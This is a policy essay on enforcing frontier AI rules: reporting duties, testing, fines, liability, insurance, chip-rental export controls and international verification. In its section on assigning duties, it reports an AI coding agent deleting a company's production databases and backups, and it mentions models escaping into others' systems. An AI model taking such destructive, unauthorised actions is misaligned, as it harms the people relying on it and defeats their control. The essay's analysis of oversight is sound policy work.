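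### Six steps, and where they were missing

Enforcement requires a threshold for when a rule applies, information about what the developer is doing, an independent test, authority to stop the model, a penalty, and a review of the decision. Anthropic's draft federal bill illustrates most of these steps. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, registered evaluators would examine a developer periodically and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk above the bill's damage threshold. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

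Most thresholds are based on computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulators can estimate the size of a training run beforehand, but often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release. A size threshold only selects which developers to examine, and neither it nor California's law defines what would make a model unacceptable. Fable 5 had a similar problem, since nobody had published how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. The Pentagon contract also specified no error rate at which Claude would become fit for autonomous weapons.

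The laws give regulators less information than they appear to. *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?*, the Institute for Law & AI's guide for technical staff, explains how little California's law requires. Every three months by default, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses less has less to report. An incident report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use, and the developer doesn't have to hand over logs. On the security of model weights, regulators and customers mostly have to rely on the developer's own description.

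Independent testing was missing when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the September accord provides only a weak version of it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor and no single method, so two clean audits may mean quite different things. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has promised more, saying in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that officials won't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". But the American testing center gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That seems too little to pay for serious testing of half a dozen developers.

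Kimi K3 is the clearest case of governments testing a model without the authority to act on the results. Two governments found that its safeguards had not prevented attempts at hacking, but they could only publish their findings. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict an American company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for noncompliance. An American statute would not have stopped Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3.

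Officials in a hurry skip review, as they did with both restrictions in June. When the executive order on testing came out, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that government involvement in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic's draft addresses this risk by having a judge review an order before it is issued, which protects developers well but could delay the response to an emergency by days. In an emergency, American courts already allow a judge to issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days. An official's emergency order could lapse on the same schedule unless a judge renewed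 it. Commerce's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this rule the department would have needed a judge's renewal to keep them in place that long.

### When a fine deters

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeds what it would earn by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue, a new model would raise that by a tenth, and the developer releases the model 60 days before it is allowed to. All three numbers are illustrative. The gain is

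$50 billion × 0.1 × 60/365 = $0.82 billion.

The maximum European fine, 3 percent of turnover, is $1.5 billion. That fine deters only if the chance of being caught exceeds 0.82/1.5, or about 55 percent. A $1 million fine doesn't deter even if the developer is certain to pay it, because the new model earns that much in under two hours.

| Penalty | Cost to the developer | Chance of being caught must exceed |
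|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million for each of the 60 days | $60 million | No chance is high enough |
| 3 percent of turnover | $1.5 billion | 55% |
| 3 percent of turnover, plus 180 days without the new model | $4.0 billion | 21% |
| 10 percent of turnover | $5 billion | 16% |

The 55 percent doesn't depend on the size of the company, because the gain and the fine both grow with revenue. A fixed fine would deter a company less as it grew. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. At that size the gain is $1.1 billion and the fine is $2 billion, so the gain is still 55 percent of the fine.

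Other assumptions matter more. If serving the extra customers costs half of the new revenue, the gain falls to $0.41 billion, and a 27 percent chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter going early. But if going early also wins customers worth another $1 billion over the following years, the gain is $1.82 billion, and even certainty of the maximum fine isn't enough. Regulators also don't usually start with the maximum.

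"Being caught" here means receiving a fine that is upheld. The regulator has to learn of the violation, a test has to confirm it, an official has to act, and the penalty has to survive in court. If each of these happens 85 percent of the time, independently, all four happen 52 percent of the time, which is too low. If any one of them never happens, the size of the fine doesn't matter.

Nobody can release a model to the public in secret, so the chance of detecting that violation is close to 100 percent. Skipped tests, careless internal use and weak protection of the weights are easier to hide. A fine large enough to stop an early launch may do very little to prevent them, and embedded evaluators or whistleblowers would probably do more than a larger fine. Open defiance of an order is the easiest violation to punish. The AI Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day exceeds the $13.7 million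 a day that the model in this example earns.

### Who should do what

Duties should go to whoever can see the danger and easily reduce it. Developers should therefore have the heaviest duties, because only they can examine a model before anyone outside uses it. They should assess the model before their own staff rely on it, protect its weights, and report every time it escapes into someone else's systems, even if it injured no one. They should also keep logs that an investigator can read. SB 53 doesn't require them to hand over these logs.

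Cloud providers can see which customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model or to run one as large as Kimi K3. They should know who those customers are and be able to cut them off when lawfully ordered to. Reading customers' data would be worse than most of the problems it was meant to solve, and it isn't necessary. Belfield describes anonymized usage reports that show an auditor whether chips are busy without revealing what they compute.

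Sites that host weights, such as Hugging Face, have much less control. They can't follow a model after somebody downloads it, and a developer they turn away can use another site. But a site could delay a new frontier-size model for a week or two unless the developer supplies test results, including tests of what happens after someone removes the safeguards. It could also take down altered versions made for plainly illegal purposes. These steps would have slowed K3's spread slightly and given outsiders test results to read, and no one should expect much more from a host.

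Business users decide what an agent may access, so they are responsible for limiting its permissions and keeping a backup it can't reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how an AI coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds in April 2026, using a credential with too many permissions. The model's developer could not have known which databases mattered. Companies that only use someone else's model need few other duties, and the July FRONTIER Act gave them the lightest ones (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

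Evaluators should report serious findings to the regulator as well as to the laboratory that hired them, and publish what access they had. Anthropic's draft lets a laboratory pay its evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The evaluators would still depend on laboratories for work, so a regulator could instead assign evaluators from a register and collect the fees itself.

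Legislatures have to set the threshold and the budget because no one else can legitimately do so. Courts have to review orders within days, and they need judges who can see classified evidence. Otherwise, claims of national security will block most appeals before they are heard.

### What liability law could add

Under liability law, people who suffer harm can make whoever caused it pay. A court can deal with an accident that nobody foresaw, whereas a regulator has to foresee a danger to write a rule against it. Liability also affects a developer's private choices. The security project that wasn't worth buying when a theft cost the developer $1 billion became worth buying once the developer also had to cover half of everyone else's losses.

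Kupor cites existing product-liability law as part of the answer, but it is uncertain how far that law covers software that acts by itself. Several bills besides the SAFE AI Act would settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue a developer for defective design, failure to warn or breach of warranty. It would also allow strict-liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* adds that a business user would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or misused it. A March 2026 Senate draft goes further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) says a victim could recover the whole loss from either the developer or the business user if both contributed, and neither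 could avoid this liability by contract. This suits AI accidents, because each side will blame the other and the victim can't examine what happened inside either company.

Liability predictably fails in some cases. If a hacker uses an altered open-weight model, the victim may never learn which model it was. A judgment against a foreign developer with no assets in the country is hard to collect. Under the AI LEAD Act, a business user can ask to be dismissed from a case only if the developer is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, which gives companies a modest reason to prefer such developers.

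Liability fails worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a $100 million precaution would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The precaution saves society $1 billion on average, but it saves a developer worth $20 billion at most $20 million, so the developer won't buy it however strict liability law is. The problem is smaller for the richest developers (Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account), but a company's value would probably collapse in the same disaster it was supposed to pay for. Courts also act years after the harm. For catastrophes, then, liability can only supplement rules that apply beforehand.

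### Why insurers can't carry the risk alone

Insurance is supposed to fix part of this, since an insurer that expects to pay claims will inspect the customer first. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes insurers simulating how often a model errs before they sell a policy, which amounts to an audit. Unlike an auditor paid by the developer, an insurer loses its own money if its inspection is sloppy.

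The policies are small, however. Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the billions in cover the largest developers want to buy don't exist "on planet Earth". Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

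Correlated losses are a bigger problem for insurers than large ones. An insurer might have 10,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million, so it can easily price the coverage. If every customer uses the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It still pays $100 million a year on average, but the $10 billion year bankrupts it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an executive at the broker Aon made this point to the Financial Times, saying the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

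Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use a standard form to exclude injuries and property damage attributable to generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Cyber insurers are instead adding AI to their policies, though often with low limits. A business could easily find that neither policy covers its AI agent's mistake. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that government policy should build an insurance market that speeds up adoption.

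David Sacks has suggested that insurance could help enforce the voluntary accord. If a company's internal team reports a safety problem and the executives ignore it, an insurer might refuse to cover those executives personally. That would give executives a strong reason to act on such reports, but it might also lead internal teams to put less in writing.

Some people in the industry want the government to cover losses too large for insurers. Doing so for free would remove the incentive that liability was meant to create. American nuclear power has a better model, in which each operator buys private insurance and all of them must contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. A similar pool among frontier developers would give each one a financial interest in its rivals' security, which they lack now. The pool would probably need more than five or six members to pay for a very large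 loss.

### Chips and rented computing power

National rules stop at the border, but the chips that AI depends on mostly come from a few companies that the United States can regulate. Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China for years, and Chinese companies have responded by renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to supply computing power to customers in China.

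The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on November 19, 2026 to try to close that route. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or about twenty other places more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

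That is a low limit. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, 750 chips would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. A Chinese company that stays under the limit therefore can't train a frontier model on rented chips.

The rule makes an unusually wide range of parties responsible. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it covers anyone who possesses the hardware, including a foreign operator that had no part in importing it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already in place can come under the rule if the operator's customers change. Exporters must ask data centers who their customers are, and a refusal to answer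 counts against the sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately avoiding the facts is no defense. Operators that already serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license.

The rule has two weaknesses. The first is that BIS adds up computing power across data centers only if they are linked. A company couldn't easily train one model at twenty unconnected sites, but it could serve customers from them, with each site just below the limit. The second weakness is legal. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and it supported a bill in Congress, which hasn't passed, to give it authority over such services. According to a law firm blog, BIS now says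 its 2023 controls covered these rentals all along. Commerce stretched the same body of law in June to cover Fable 5. Anthropic didn't challenge that, but a foreign data center with good lawyers might challenge the rule.

The rule also limits who gets computing power regardless of how safely they use it, so a careful Chinese developer faces the same limit as a reckless one.

### Verifying an agreement between states

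Belfield proposes that countries regulate their own frontier AI developers, that an international agency inspect those national systems, and that only countries that pass be allowed to import the best chips. The proposal is modeled on the nuclear regime, but AI is easier to control in one respect because fewer companies make the key goods. Each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

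Enforcement would combine several methods. Companies would notify their government before a large training run. Every advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would make random visits to confirm that chips were at their registered locations. Auditors could also send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, a small puzzle that an idle chip answers promptly. A late answer suggests that the chip is doing work its owner hasn't declared.

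Auditors can check a random sample of chips, which makes verification less work than it sounds. If a country secretly uses 10 percent of its declared chips, 20 random challenges have an 88 percent chance of hitting at least one of them. If it uses 1 percent, auditors need about 300 challenges to reach 95 percent. A similar commercial check already exists on a small scale. A January 2026 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires an independent laboratory to examine every licensed shipment of advanced chips to China.

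Challenges can't detect anything in an undeclared data center, so the scheme depends on the registry, and millions of chips are already in use without one. Belfield also assumed that progress would keep depending mainly on more computing power. Better algorithms or training spread over many small sites would weaken the scheme. Counting chips also reveals little about whether a developer protects its weights or gives its own staff access to an unsafe model. To check that, inspectors would need to enter the most secure buildings in both countries, which both countries' security services will dislike.

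Belfield expected such institutions to grow step by step, over years or decades, from rules that existed in 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of those rules, an American order requiring developers to report large training runs.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to start on this during its presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for an agreement that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to sign in Manchester. The principles are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check them, and that AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI will publish proposed technical standards before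 the G20 meets in Miami.

Of the six steps, this covers information and independent testing. It has no threshold yet, and no authority, penalty or review. G20 agreements also aren't legally binding. It could still be worth having, because a shared incident report format, and tests that several governments accept, would save developers from repeating work in each country and provide something to verify under a later treaty.

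The political prospects for enforcement look poor. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the whole G20, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes a preference for existing regulators over new ones and large unresolved differences on safety. President Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

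Timing is a worse problem. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit's dates as November 27 and 28, 2027. Anthropic thinks its systems might automate the work of top research teams months before then. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI told Burnham there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait for the summit.

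### Do domestic rules hand the lead to others?

The usual objection is that a country can bind only its own companies, so slowing them down gives away the lead without keeping the danger out. As Kupor put it, there is "no magical kill switch" that stops adversaries when America decides to slow down.

The strength of this objection depends on how much delay a rule causes. Publishing a framework or reporting a break-in causes none. A test that starts before the model is finished may add a week or two. A compulsory wait between model generations adds months, which is a serious concern because the American lead is itself only a few months.

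This year's evidence is ambiguous. American companies lost weeks to government restrictions and their own pauses, and the measured gap shrank by a month between Kimi K3 and its successor, as the objection predicts. But the gap had moved by about two months between 2024 and 2025, when nobody was pausing, so a one-month change is within normal variation.

Two other facts count against the objection. The rush to rent chips in Southeast Asia suggests that Chinese developers were short of computing power, and a rival short of chips can't simply speed up when the leader slows down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also face the most pressure from each other, since their best models are only a few points apart. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does. A domestic rule would solve that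 part of the problem without China's help.

A long slowdown would require China's agreement. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* finds that the usual plan, which Amodei shares, contradicts itself by restricting China's chip supply while also asking China to accept limits on automated AI research. With few chips, China's main hope of catching up is better algorithms, and the proposed limits would take that away, so China would do better to refuse. LawAI therefore recommends that the United States give China access to chips on equal terms if China accepts the limits. The Star reports that a Chinese state broadcaster's social media account had already accused Washington of using safety to assert control over the technology, and an offer of equal access would at least address that accusation.

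It would also give up the lead that many Americans regard as their protection. If China broke its promise about research, which it could do overnight, the United States couldn't take back a million chips. A data center, however, can cut off rented computing power the same day. The November rule allows large rentals with a license, so Commerce could license more computing power in stages, each conditional on inspections that China had actually allowed.
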